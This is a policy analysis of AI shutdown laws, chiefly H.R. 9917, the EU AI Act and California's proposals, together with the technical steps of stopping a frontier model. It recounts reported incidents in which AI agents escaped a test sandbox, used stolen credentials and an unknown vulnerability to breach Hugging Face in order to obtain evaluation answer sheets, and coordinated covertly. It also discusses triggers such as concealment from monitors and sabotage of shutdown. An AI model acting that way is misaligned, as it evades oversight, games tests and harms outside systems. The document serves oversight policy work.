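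These conditions don't require the company to have developed the model, so a cloud company that hosts another firm's model and earns enough from it could also have to comply. Covering hosts may be useful because they control the machines, but Lieu's office refers throughout to developers. If two companies run copies of the same model, the bill also doesn't make clear whether each must be able to stop only its own copies.

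The revenue condition could cause a more serious problem. It depends on what a company earned from "such technology" in the previous year, and the bill defines the technology as an individual AI system. If a developer releases a new model in March 2027, it will have earned nothing from that model in 2026. On a literal reading, the bill wouldn't cover the model before January 2028, by which time the developer may have replaced it. The sponsors surely didn't intend this, and an agency or court could treat a whole family of models as one technology. But the bill should say so plainly, because developers now replace models so often that the literal reading would exempt most of the newest ones.

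The three conditions would exempt nearly all firms that make prescription software like Paul's. A firm that builds a prescription checker on a frontier model operates a product that incorporates the technology, and it may well sell access to that technology, but very few such firms earn $500 million from it. A shutdown of the underlying model would still stop their products.

### Internal models and public weights

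Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads Lieu's bill as covering only systems that companies offer to others, so a company that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally would not have to comply. The article points out that this gap matters because the Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu's office, however, presents the bill as a response to that breach.

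One reading partly reconciles them. The definition of the company includes the condition about offering technology to others, while the definition of the technology contains only the $100 million threshold. A company that qualifies because of the products it sells must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include an unreleased model. OpenAI would then need a switch for its internal models because it sells others, but a laboratory that sold nothing would not need one, however dangerous its models. This result is odd, and a court might well prefer the narrower reading, especially as another of the four abilities is to end "user access".

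Drafters can easily write bills that explicitly cover internal models. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a frontier model's "development, deployment, or internal use". SB 1047 had much the same effect because its duty began before training.

Shutdown requirements are harder to apply to models with public weights, because no law can give a developer control over copies it has already released. According to Ted Lieu's office, the AI Kill Switch Act as written would not affect these models, though the office didn't rule out including them in an alert system later. The Act's definitions mostly support that reading, since a developer that only publishes weights runs no service and may earn little from the model.

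The difficulty comes when one company both publishes a model's weights and sells a hosted version that earns over $500 million. It then meets all three conditions and must be able to shut down a technology that thousands of other people are running. Limiting the requirement to models under the developer's control, as SB 1047 did, would settle the matter. Without such a limit, a strict reading would make it illegal for the largest companies to publish the weights of their most expensive models. Some people would welcome that result, but Congress should decide it openly rather than leave it to be inferred from the phrase "shut down".

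### From four abilities to binding rules

The bill would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to require the four abilities by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Companies would have no shutdown duty under the bill until CISA issued a rule, even if it missed the deadline. SB 1047 instead placed its duty directly on developers.

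Ninety days is short, since federal agencies often need more than a year to propose a rule, collect comments and issue a final version. Within those ninety days, CISA would also have to review the bill's definitions of the companies and technology it covers, and consider national security, the burden on small businesses, what the systems can do, and how developers make model weights available. The bill's thresholds are a starting point that the agency would revisit each year.

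The deadlines are in a strange order, because companies would have to comply with the binding rule before seeing CISA's advice on how to do it. CISA would publish its voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, three months after the rule. The first annual revision of the rule, about fifteen months after enactment, would be CISA's first chance to incorporate what it had learned from the standards. The bill does not link the standards to the rule, so following them would not create a presumption of compliance of the kind the EU uses.

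The bill would also leave CISA to decide most of the details an engineer needs. The agency could require a shutdown within a fixed number of minutes, set a schedule of drills and list the places where copies of a model might be running. It could also satisfy the bill by only repeating the four abilities almost word for word.

This arrangement has a legal advantage. In 2024, the US Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must interpret unclear statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. The Court also recognised that Congress can expressly let an agency define a term. H.R. 9917 expressly lets CISA define the companies and technology it covers, so CISA would have a fairly strong position if a developer challenged those definitions. The bill doesn't do this for "shut down", so CISA would have to rely on its general power to write the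 rule. Under a mandate like Kennedy's, judges would decide what "advanced" means unless Congress gave an agency similar powers.

Annual revision is an easy way to keep the rule current with the technology. It also lets companies lobby every year for a higher threshold, and a Secretary who disliked the law could use it to narrow the law's coverage. The bill sets no minimum coverage that would prevent this.

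### Duties on users, and a ban

Most AI systems reach the public through other organisations, and some lawmakers want those organisations to be able to stop them. Josh Gottheimer's office says in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that most organisations can't reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are running in their systems, who built them or what they can reach. Employees may have started some, and others may have come with a supplier's software. Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act is meant to let businesses and federal agencies see such agents in their own networks and stop them. According to Crowell & Moring, it would do this through standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company's own staff are probably more likely than the model's developer to notice one misbehaving agent, and they can stop it without disturbing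 anyone else.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is similar. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help select job applicants or run critical infrastructure. The system's maker must design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The maker can build in the means of oversight or specify measures for the user to put in place. The overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too readily, and disregard or reverse its output.

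Most shutdown proposals leave for later the problem that stopping a system can itself cause harm. For example, stopping the software that controls a water pump could flood the station. The words "safe state" in Article 14 address this problem, but the article requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so much depends on what regulators and standards bodies accept.

Article 14 covers almost the opposite set of systems from the AI Kill Switch Act. A frontier model is not high-risk merely because it is powerful, but a simple program can be if an employer uses it to reject applicants. In the version of the EU AI Act adopted in 2024, the high-risk category also includes much of the software that European law treats as a medical device. So in Europe, the answer to Paul's question would often be that the software's maker must provide a way to stop it. But as of December 2026,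 the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, had not begun to apply.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 lost its shutdown duty during drafting. An early version required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted text requires only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. It doesn't require a manual override, though an operator might well include one in that policy.

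Other states could still try to require a shutdown switch. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar them from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas, which Broadband Breakfast lists as risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A shutdown requirement doesn't clearly fall into any of these. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, outlined a revision that would leave more protective state laws in place.

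The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further than any shutdown requirement by prohibiting the release of superintelligent AI. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. The bill thus uses resistance to shutdown to help identify systems that nobody may release, whereas Kennedy and Lieu treat it as a fault for engineers to prevent. An inspector would have a hard time applying this criterion, since the only sure proof that a system can resist shutdown is that it has done so.

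### The texts compared

| Text | Who must comply | What they must be able to do | What it leaves open | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's proposal | AI companies | Use a kill switch if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself | Mechanism, thresholds and speed | Senate testimony from 2023 |
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million; large computing clusters | Promptly stop training, the model and modified versions under the developer's control | "Promptly"; mechanism | Vetoed in September 2024 |
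| AI Emergency Button Act, as Kennedy describes it | Sellers of advanced models in the US | Shut the model down in an emergency | "Advanced"; mechanism; speed; when to use it | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that offer systems above $100 million in computing and earn $500 million from them | Stop inference, end access, suspend accounts, shut down | Speed; testing; unreleased models; annual changes to coverage | In a House committee |
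| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations that use agents | See and stop agents in their own networks | Details left to NIST | Introduced in September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk systems | Let a person halt the system in a safe state | Mechanism; what is proportionate | Law, but the duty does not yet apply |
| Montana Right to Compute Act | Operators using AI to control critical infrastructure | No required shutdown ability; they need a risk management policy | Contents of the policy | Law since 2025 |

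H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, when Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then have more influence, because House Democrats won a majority in the midterm elections and have chosen him as their caucus chair. Crowell & Moring expect the new majorities to press for frontier safety laws but consider the scope and timing uncertain while the other party holds the White House. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Voters can support that capability without having a view on details such as chip-hours, calendar years or copies on other people's computers.

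## Who should be able to order a shutdown, and on what evidence?

A developer may decide not to use a working shutdown mechanism, perhaps because its managers doubt that the danger is real or hope to fix the problem while the system keeps running. Lawmakers therefore have to decide who can order a shutdown and on what evidence. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that it is still dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

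### Companies, federal departments and states

Senator Kennedy's bill would leave the shutdown decision to the company that owns the model. The company's engineers will probably notice a problem first, and they know which customers rely on the system. No politician could use the switch to punish a company. Companies sometimes hold back a model without being ordered to. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI said in late November that they had recently paused the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. They were asking for stricter rules at the time, so they evidently don't think voluntary pauses are enough.

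H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an emergency order requiring a developer to restrict or stop a particular AI system. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. The developer would still operate the controls, since the bill gives officials no access to its servers.

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte (a California Republican) and Lori Trahan, would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power. Because that power covers development and internal use as well as release, an order could in effect suspend a model completely, even one that no customer had ever used.

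California may let state officials order a shutdown. Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, asked state agencies in September 2026 how the state could require a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. CalMatters describes the proposed power as a backstop for when companies refuse to contain a dangerous system. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, does not mention refusal and says officials could act if they had compelling evidence that a catastrophe was imminent or that people were in serious danger of losing control of the system. A statute that required a refusal would not let the state order a shutdown when a company was trying hard to contain its model and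 failing.

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. It reconvenes on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

A federal department can draw on intelligence reports and issue one order for the whole country, but its willingness to act depends on the president. In September Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown in AI development as a "conspiracy", although his Commerce Department had restricted two models three months earlier. California could act when the federal government would not, but its orders would probably affect people far outside the state, because stopping a dangerous model only for Californians would do little good.

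Nagle (2026), in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, reports that four nonprofit organisations have instead gone to court, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI. A judge is harder to pressure than a cabinet secretary but has to wait for a lawsuit and usually hears both sides before ruling, so a court is better suited to a long dispute about development than to a system that is misbehaving now.

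### How sure does an official need to be?

An official who waits for certainty will usually act too late. A simple calculation shows how much less than certainty might justify an order. Let p be the probability that the system will cause a disaster if it keeps running, e the probability that a shutdown would prevent the disaster, H the harm from the disaster and C the cost of stopping the system. An order is worthwhile when

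p × e × H > C

Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster would do 100 units of harm and stopping the system would do 1 unit. If a shutdown always works, it is worth ordering when the probability of disaster is above 1 per cent. If it works only one time in five, the threshold rises to 5 per cent. So even an unreliable shutdown can be worth ordering, but it needs stronger evidence.

The same calculation shows why a company might wait too long to order a shutdown. If the company would bear the full 1 unit of loss from the shutdown but only 10 of the 100 units of harm, its own threshold is 10 per cent. A government official who expects the blame for a disaster, and loses nothing from an outage, may order a shutdown too readily. An official who hears mostly from the company's customers may wait too long.

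#### Milder measures

Officials can also choose something milder than a full shutdown. H.R. 9917 would have Homeland Security consider a graduated response, ranging from slowing a system to stopping it, depending on the severity of the danger. Suppose that slowing the system costs only 0.1 units and removes half the danger. Slowing it is then worthwhile once the probability of disaster passes 0.2 per cent. A full shutdown costs another 0.9 units and removes the other half of the danger, so it becomes the better choice only above 1.8 per cent. The 1 per cent threshold for a full shutdown is therefore too low when a milder measure like this is available.

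#### False alarms

Low thresholds also produce many false alarms. Suppose one in every 1,000 reported incidents involves a dangerous system, and officials flag nine out of ten of those but also flag one in twenty harmless systems. Out of 10,000 incidents, they would flag 9 dangerous systems and about 500 harmless ones, so a flagged system would have slightly less than a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous.

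If shutdowns always worked, stopping every flagged system would still make sense, because it would cause about 509 units of harm and prevent 900. But about 98 per cent of the shutdowns would be unnecessary, and after the first few dozen, few companies or voters would believe the next warning. If shutdowns worked one time in five, they would prevent only 180 units of harm, less than the policy would cause.

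More evidence would improve these odds, but gathering it takes time. Ordering a short pause while investigators look is often the sensible compromise, because pausing a system for a day disrupts much less than pausing it indefinitely.

### What would trigger an order under H.R. 9917?

Legislators don't normally write probabilities into a statute. They write a trigger, the event or evidence that must exist before an emergency order is allowed. Under the US House of Representatives text, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, which means one of four things:

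- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

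The bill gives four examples of loss of control. The system might disobey instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, alter its own safety restrictions without authorisation, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorised access to its own model weights.

Only the second trigger requires anyone to have suffered harm. The other three would let the Secretary step in earlier, which makes sense because a system that sabotages its own shutdown is harder to stop later. The first trigger doesn't require the AI to be at fault, since an employee who blocked a lawful shutdown instruction, or a hacker who intercepted it, could also set it off.

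However, the emergency power applies only after the incident has happened. Ted Lieu's office quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. The phrase "credible risk" appears in the bill's passage on the graduated response that Homeland Security must consider when it writes its rules, but the emergency power has no such wording. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) also describes a wider power than the bill grants, one over models that the government deems too dangerous.

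The bill handles deliberate misuse poorly. If a model helps a terrorist design a pathogen on request, it has hidden nothing, sabotaged nothing and perhaps done just what its user intended. After ten deaths, the Secretary could argue that the developer never intended this conduct, but it is hard to see which trigger would apply before then.

The bill is also very broad in places, because it sets no minimum severity for concealment or loss of control. Read literally, it counts a coding agent hiding a failed test from its monitor as a covered incident, and the Secretary could issue an order over it. The only protection against an absurd order is the requirement that it be proportionate.

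California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents only if they involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, so most computer break-ins don't count. A 2025 Senate bill uses a much broader definition. Its "adverse AI incidents" include deceiving human operators and major harm to the labour market, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. This broad definition does little harm in the evaluation programme the bill would set up, but if it were used to trigger shutdowns, an official could stop a model for putting people out of work.

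### Would the bill have covered the incidents of 2026?

A test that went wrong prompted the House bill. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one still in internal testing. Anadolu Agency reports that the models escaped the restrictions of the test environment, used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability, and gained access to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

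According to Semafor, the agents were trying to get the answer sheets for the evaluation. METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated and reported in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

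Anthropic then disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the testers had told the Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. The models broke into real outside systems, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

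All these incidents happened before or outside commercial use. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) considers this a new policy problem because the failure was in how the companies ran their tests, not in their product safeguards. It also cites a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong, though that total doesn't show how many were serious.

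#### The exclusion for testing

H.R. 9917 counts an occurrence as a covered incident only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion is useful because testers deliberately try to get models to hide things and resist shutdown, and companies would have a reason to test less if every successful attempt were a covered incident.

The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that uses adversarial methods to find flaws, done in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions. Hugging Face's real servers were not part of a controlled environment, so the break-in probably doesn't count as red-teaming. The remaining category is "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

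OpenAI's lawyers would have a good argument that an evaluation with a leaky sandbox is exempt. If red-teaming is structured testing with those particular features, then "other" structured testing must lack at least one of them, and the missing one could be the controlled environment. Homeland Security could reply that "outside" refers to where the conduct took place, and that the test ended where the models got out. This reading fits the bill's purpose much better, since OpenAI's would exempt the escapes that alarmed Congress. But the text supports both readings, and a court would have to choose between them after the emergency. Anadolu Agency also doubts that the incident would have triggered the bill.

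If the government won that point, it would still have to match the incident to one of the four triggers. Breaking out of the test environment looks like altering safety restrictions without authorisation, so the OpenAI case probably fits loss of control. The Claude incidents are harder to classify. The models hid nothing and altered no restriction, because they were connected to the internet by human mistake. They were also pursuing the goal that Anthropic had given them. Anthropic didn't intend an attack on real companies, but the trigger requires an unintended *goal*, and a reckless way of reaching an intended goal may not qualify.

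There is also the doubt, already noted, about whether the bill covers models that a company has not released.

Congress could fix most of this with a small change: applying the exclusion only while a test's effects stay within systems whose owners have agreed to take part. Testers could then provoke a model freely inside the sandbox, but an intrusion into anyone else's computers would count, whatever the model was trying to achieve.

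Europe has a similar problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that incidents like the one at Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act according to its purpose. It cites two other OpenAI incidents, one in May involving the software package distributor RubyGems and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first and has not said whether it reported the second to the EU's AI Office, perhaps partly because the law is unclear.

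### What happens after an order

Under H.R. 9917, if the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred and orders a company to stop its model, the company must act as soon as practicable. It must also preserve the model weights and operating records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

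The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If it asks at the deadline, the Secretary has until noon the following Monday to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A company could therefore lose a week of business without an explanation. The official it appeals to is also the one who issued the order.

The company can also challenge the order in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days. The bill doesn't make the company wait for the Secretary's answer first, and it doesn't stop the court from suspending the order under its general powers. It sets no deadline for the court either.

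The California report recommends a somewhat different procedure, which UA.News outlines.

| | H.R. 9917 | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| What must exist first | A covered incident that has already occurred | Compelling evidence that a catastrophe is imminent or that people may well lose control of the system |
| Limit on the measure | Proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
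| Effect while the developer objects | In force unless a court suspends it | In force unless a court suspends it |
| End of the order | No end date | When the imminent danger has passed |
| Afterwards | Compliance audit and report to Congress | State investigation and updated safety guidance |

California's trigger would let officials act on a credible warning before any incident. It would also cover misuse, if there were good enough evidence of an imminent catastrophe. An official can have compelling evidence that a system has a 5 per cent chance of escaping control, so a "compelling evidence" standard is compatible with acting on a probability of 1 or 5 per cent, though it sounds much more demanding. The legislature would need to make clear whether a chance that small is enough to order a shutdown.

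The two limits could also lead to different orders. Suppose a model has been hiding some of its actions from its monitor, and cutting off its access to outside tools would make it harmless. Under H.R. 9917, a Secretary who considered the concealment very serious could call a full shutdown proportionate. Under the California proposal, officials could only remove the tools. California's stricter limit protects customers better, but it requires officials to judge which measures would be enough when they know least about the system, and if they choose too weak a measure, a dangerous model keeps running.

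Under H.R. 9917, proportionality also depends on the incident and not on the harm a shutdown would cause. Homeland Security must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the emergency power has no such express requirement. In terms of the earlier calculation, the Secretary must consider p and H but isn't expressly required to consider C.

The order's open-ended duration is a clearer defect. A model could remain off long after its developer had fixed the problem, because nothing in the bill requires the Secretary to lift the order. California's approach is better here, and an order that expired automatically after a week or two, but could be renewed on new evidence, would be better still.

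### Where officials would get their evidence

The House bill's 15-day limit for reporting incidents is poorly suited to its emergency power, because an order issued two weeks after an escape may be too late to help. The Secretary can demand documents and testimony, but would first have to know that something had happened.

The California report would cut the time limit for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Licensed outside bodies, called independent verification organisations, would also test models and give regulators their unredacted findings. Random Length News adds that companies would have to prepare verified containment protocols, so an official ordering a shutdown would at least know what the company planned to do.

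These bodies may not be fully independent while the AI companies choose and pay them. CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The report suggests that the state might assign the evaluations itself. This would be well worth the extra bureaucracy for shutdown decisions, because an auditor that fears losing a client has the most reason to soften its findings when they are alarming.

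### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government has already used its powers to take frontier models off the market without a shutdown law. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the ban included the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

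The government used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. These can apply inside the United States, because the law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls this the first known directive of its kind under these powers.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Any graduated response could likewise become a full shutdown if the developer lacks the tools to carry it out.

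Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, and it considered the problem narrow. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the department about the weakness.

On 26 June the department let around 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't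 mind extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

Ted Lieu's office says that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" and offers the AI Kill Switch Act as a remedy. The Act fits this case poorly because a known way around a model's safeguards is not a covered incident when the model has not concealed anything, resisted shutdown or caused damage. The sponsors cite two events in support of their bill, the Hugging Face attack and the June order, but the emergency power doesn't clearly cover either.

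Export law is even less suited to loss of control, because a ban on foreign users does nothing about a model that misbehaves for American ones. The main export-control statute, passed in 2018, also exempts its decisions from most of the usual rules on judicial review of agencies, so a company has little prospect of a quick and thorough hearing. H.R. 9917 at least sets a deadline for an answer and names a court.

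### Should the government have this power at all?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, thinks the government should not have this power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls a mandated switch over any information technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", and he worries particularly about free speech. The article describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly because central control of the internet could threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

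Political misuse of shutdown orders is a serious worry because millions of people use AI models to write, search and argue. An administration could call an answer it disliked evidence of an unintended goal, and the threat of an order might be enough to get the answer changed. Altman's complaint shows how such influence could work, because OpenAI limited its launch after a request.

Supporters reply that the bill restrains the government by limiting orders to covered incidents, requiring proportionate measures and reports to Congress, and allowing appeals to a court. They could add that the June order shows officials already have a similar power with fewer restraints. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

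That argument would be stronger if the bill replaced the older power, but it leaves export controls as they are. An administration could use whichever law suited it. The bill also doesn't require the Secretary to give the company reasons with the order, so Anthropic's complaint about an unexplained letter could easily recur. Congress could answer much of Thierer's objection by requiring written reasons and a fixed expiry, and by explicitly banning orders based on the opinions a model expresses.

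Thierer also thinks it "very unlikely" that officials could use the bill quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. The June episode is some evidence against him, because Anthropic took down two models within hours of receiving a letter. But Anthropic cooperated and had control of both models, and the government had deliberated before sending the letter. In the Hugging Face case, officials would have needed to learn about the attack while it was still going on.

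He also objects that companies might treat the legal requirement as a "false baseline of safety" and stop competing to do better, and that American firms would face burdens Chinese firms don't. He blames years of approvals and paperwork for letting China dominate the commercial drone market, and sees a similar danger here. The comparison is weak for a shutdown power, since H.R. 9917 doesn't make anyone wait for approval before releasing a model. The risk of a sudden order could still put off customers, especially foreign ones who remember June. But Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, says that brakes let cars go fast, and that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in high-stakes markets.

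Both effects could be real. A hospital will prefer a supplier that can stop a faulty agent, but it will also want to know that an official in Washington can't switch off its software overnight because of an incident at a bank. The bill would make companies notify users about an order as soon as practicable, which may be after the service has stopped. A working backup would help a hospital much more than the notice, and it is among the measures that Homeland Security must consider requiring.

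Public fear will make these decisions harder. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. After another well-publicised escape, a Secretary would face strong pressure to order a shutdown, whether or not the model was still dangerous.

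## What has to happen technically for a frontier model to be stopped?

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic had to carry out a shutdown in one evening in response to a government letter. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Grounded*. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that a source told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model. By 9:59 pm, software sending requests to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was getting an error message that pointed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The shutdown therefore took at most 4 hours and 38 minutes, and possibly far less.

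This was close to the easiest possible case, because a cooperative developer was stopping two known models that didn't resist. In a real loss of control, much of the work would come before and after the part Anthropic finished that evening.

### Eight steps, and how each can fail

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Logs, alarms, complaints from customers or victims | A report that a particular system is misbehaving | Nobody is watching, or the victim can't tell whose system it is |
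| Decide | The report and an estimate of the harm from stopping | An instruction that names the model and the measure | The person with authority is unreachable or doubts the evidence |
| Send the command | The instruction, with proof that it is genuine | A stop signal at every site that runs the model | A site is missing from the list, or the control system is down too |
| Stop inference | The stop signal | Servers that no longer produce outputs | Servers restart automatically, or a host doesn't respond |
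| Cut off agents | Records of their credentials, helpers and scheduled tasks | Agents that can't act and no tasks waiting to start | The records are incomplete, or the tasks run on outsiders' machines |
| Secure the weights | A list of every stored copy | Locked copies, including one for investigators | Someone has stolen, published or forgotten a copy |
| Move dependent services | A list of users and a backup they have tested | Services that run on another model, on simpler software or by hand | The backup uses the same model or has too little capacity |
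| Confirm | Logs, network traffic and test requests | Evidence that the system has stopped and can't restart | The checks cover only the sites on the original list |

Sending the shutdown command is usually the quickest step, but it can fail. Large online services run software that starts a replacement whenever a server program crashes. If an engineer stops a model without first setting the required number of copies to zero, that software may start it again a few seconds later.

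Noticing the problem can take much longer than stopping the model. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A rule that gave a developer fifteen minutes to stop inference after an order would have covered about 0.25% of that time.

Detection depends mainly on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little outside checking, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025). Outside researchers have also found gaps in laboratories' internal monitoring. The RAND report adds that developers' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so even a good alarm may not lead to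 a quick decision.

People can fail to use a stop mechanism even when the danger is in plain sight. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Boston-area station and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, uses the case to argue that a stop is an institutional practice as well as a device.

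He also had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. The figures cover only reported incidents, and judging what would have made a stop possible takes more guesswork than counting stops. Still, they suggest that a duty to build shutdown technology would help most with agents and least with, say, a biased scoring program that its owner could have switched off at any time.

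A chain of eight steps is also less reliable than any one of them. If each step worked 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work 66 per cent of the time. To reach 95 per cent overall, each step would have to work about 99.4 per cent of the time. Real steps aren't independent, because a well-run company will tend to be good at all of them, and some failures are only partial. Even so, a drill that tests only the stop command leaves most of the chain untested.

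### What agents leave running

An agent acts on outside systems, such as an email account, a code repository or a bank, using credentials (passwords and digital keys). Stopping inference does not cancel these credentials or the tasks the agent has already started.

An agent that handles a company's purchases might have given part of its work to three other agents, told the bank to pay a supplier at midnight, and emailed an order to a second supplier. When the developer stops inference, all four agents stop. Cancelling their credentials prevents any other program from using their access. The bank will still send the money at midnight unless somebody asks it not to, and the second supplier may already have shipped the goods.

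*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) lays out a procedure for stopping agents during tests. A shutdown controller keeps records of what each agent has started, and the agents must not be able to alter those records. When a stopping condition is met, the controller finds the related work, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. It then looks for anything that could continue or restart.

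With complete records, the controller can shut down one agent's work and leave the rest alone, but it may have to interrupt unrelated tasks to be safe if the records are poor. Even a perfect controller can stop only activity still under the evaluator's control, so it could not stop the bank's midnight payment.

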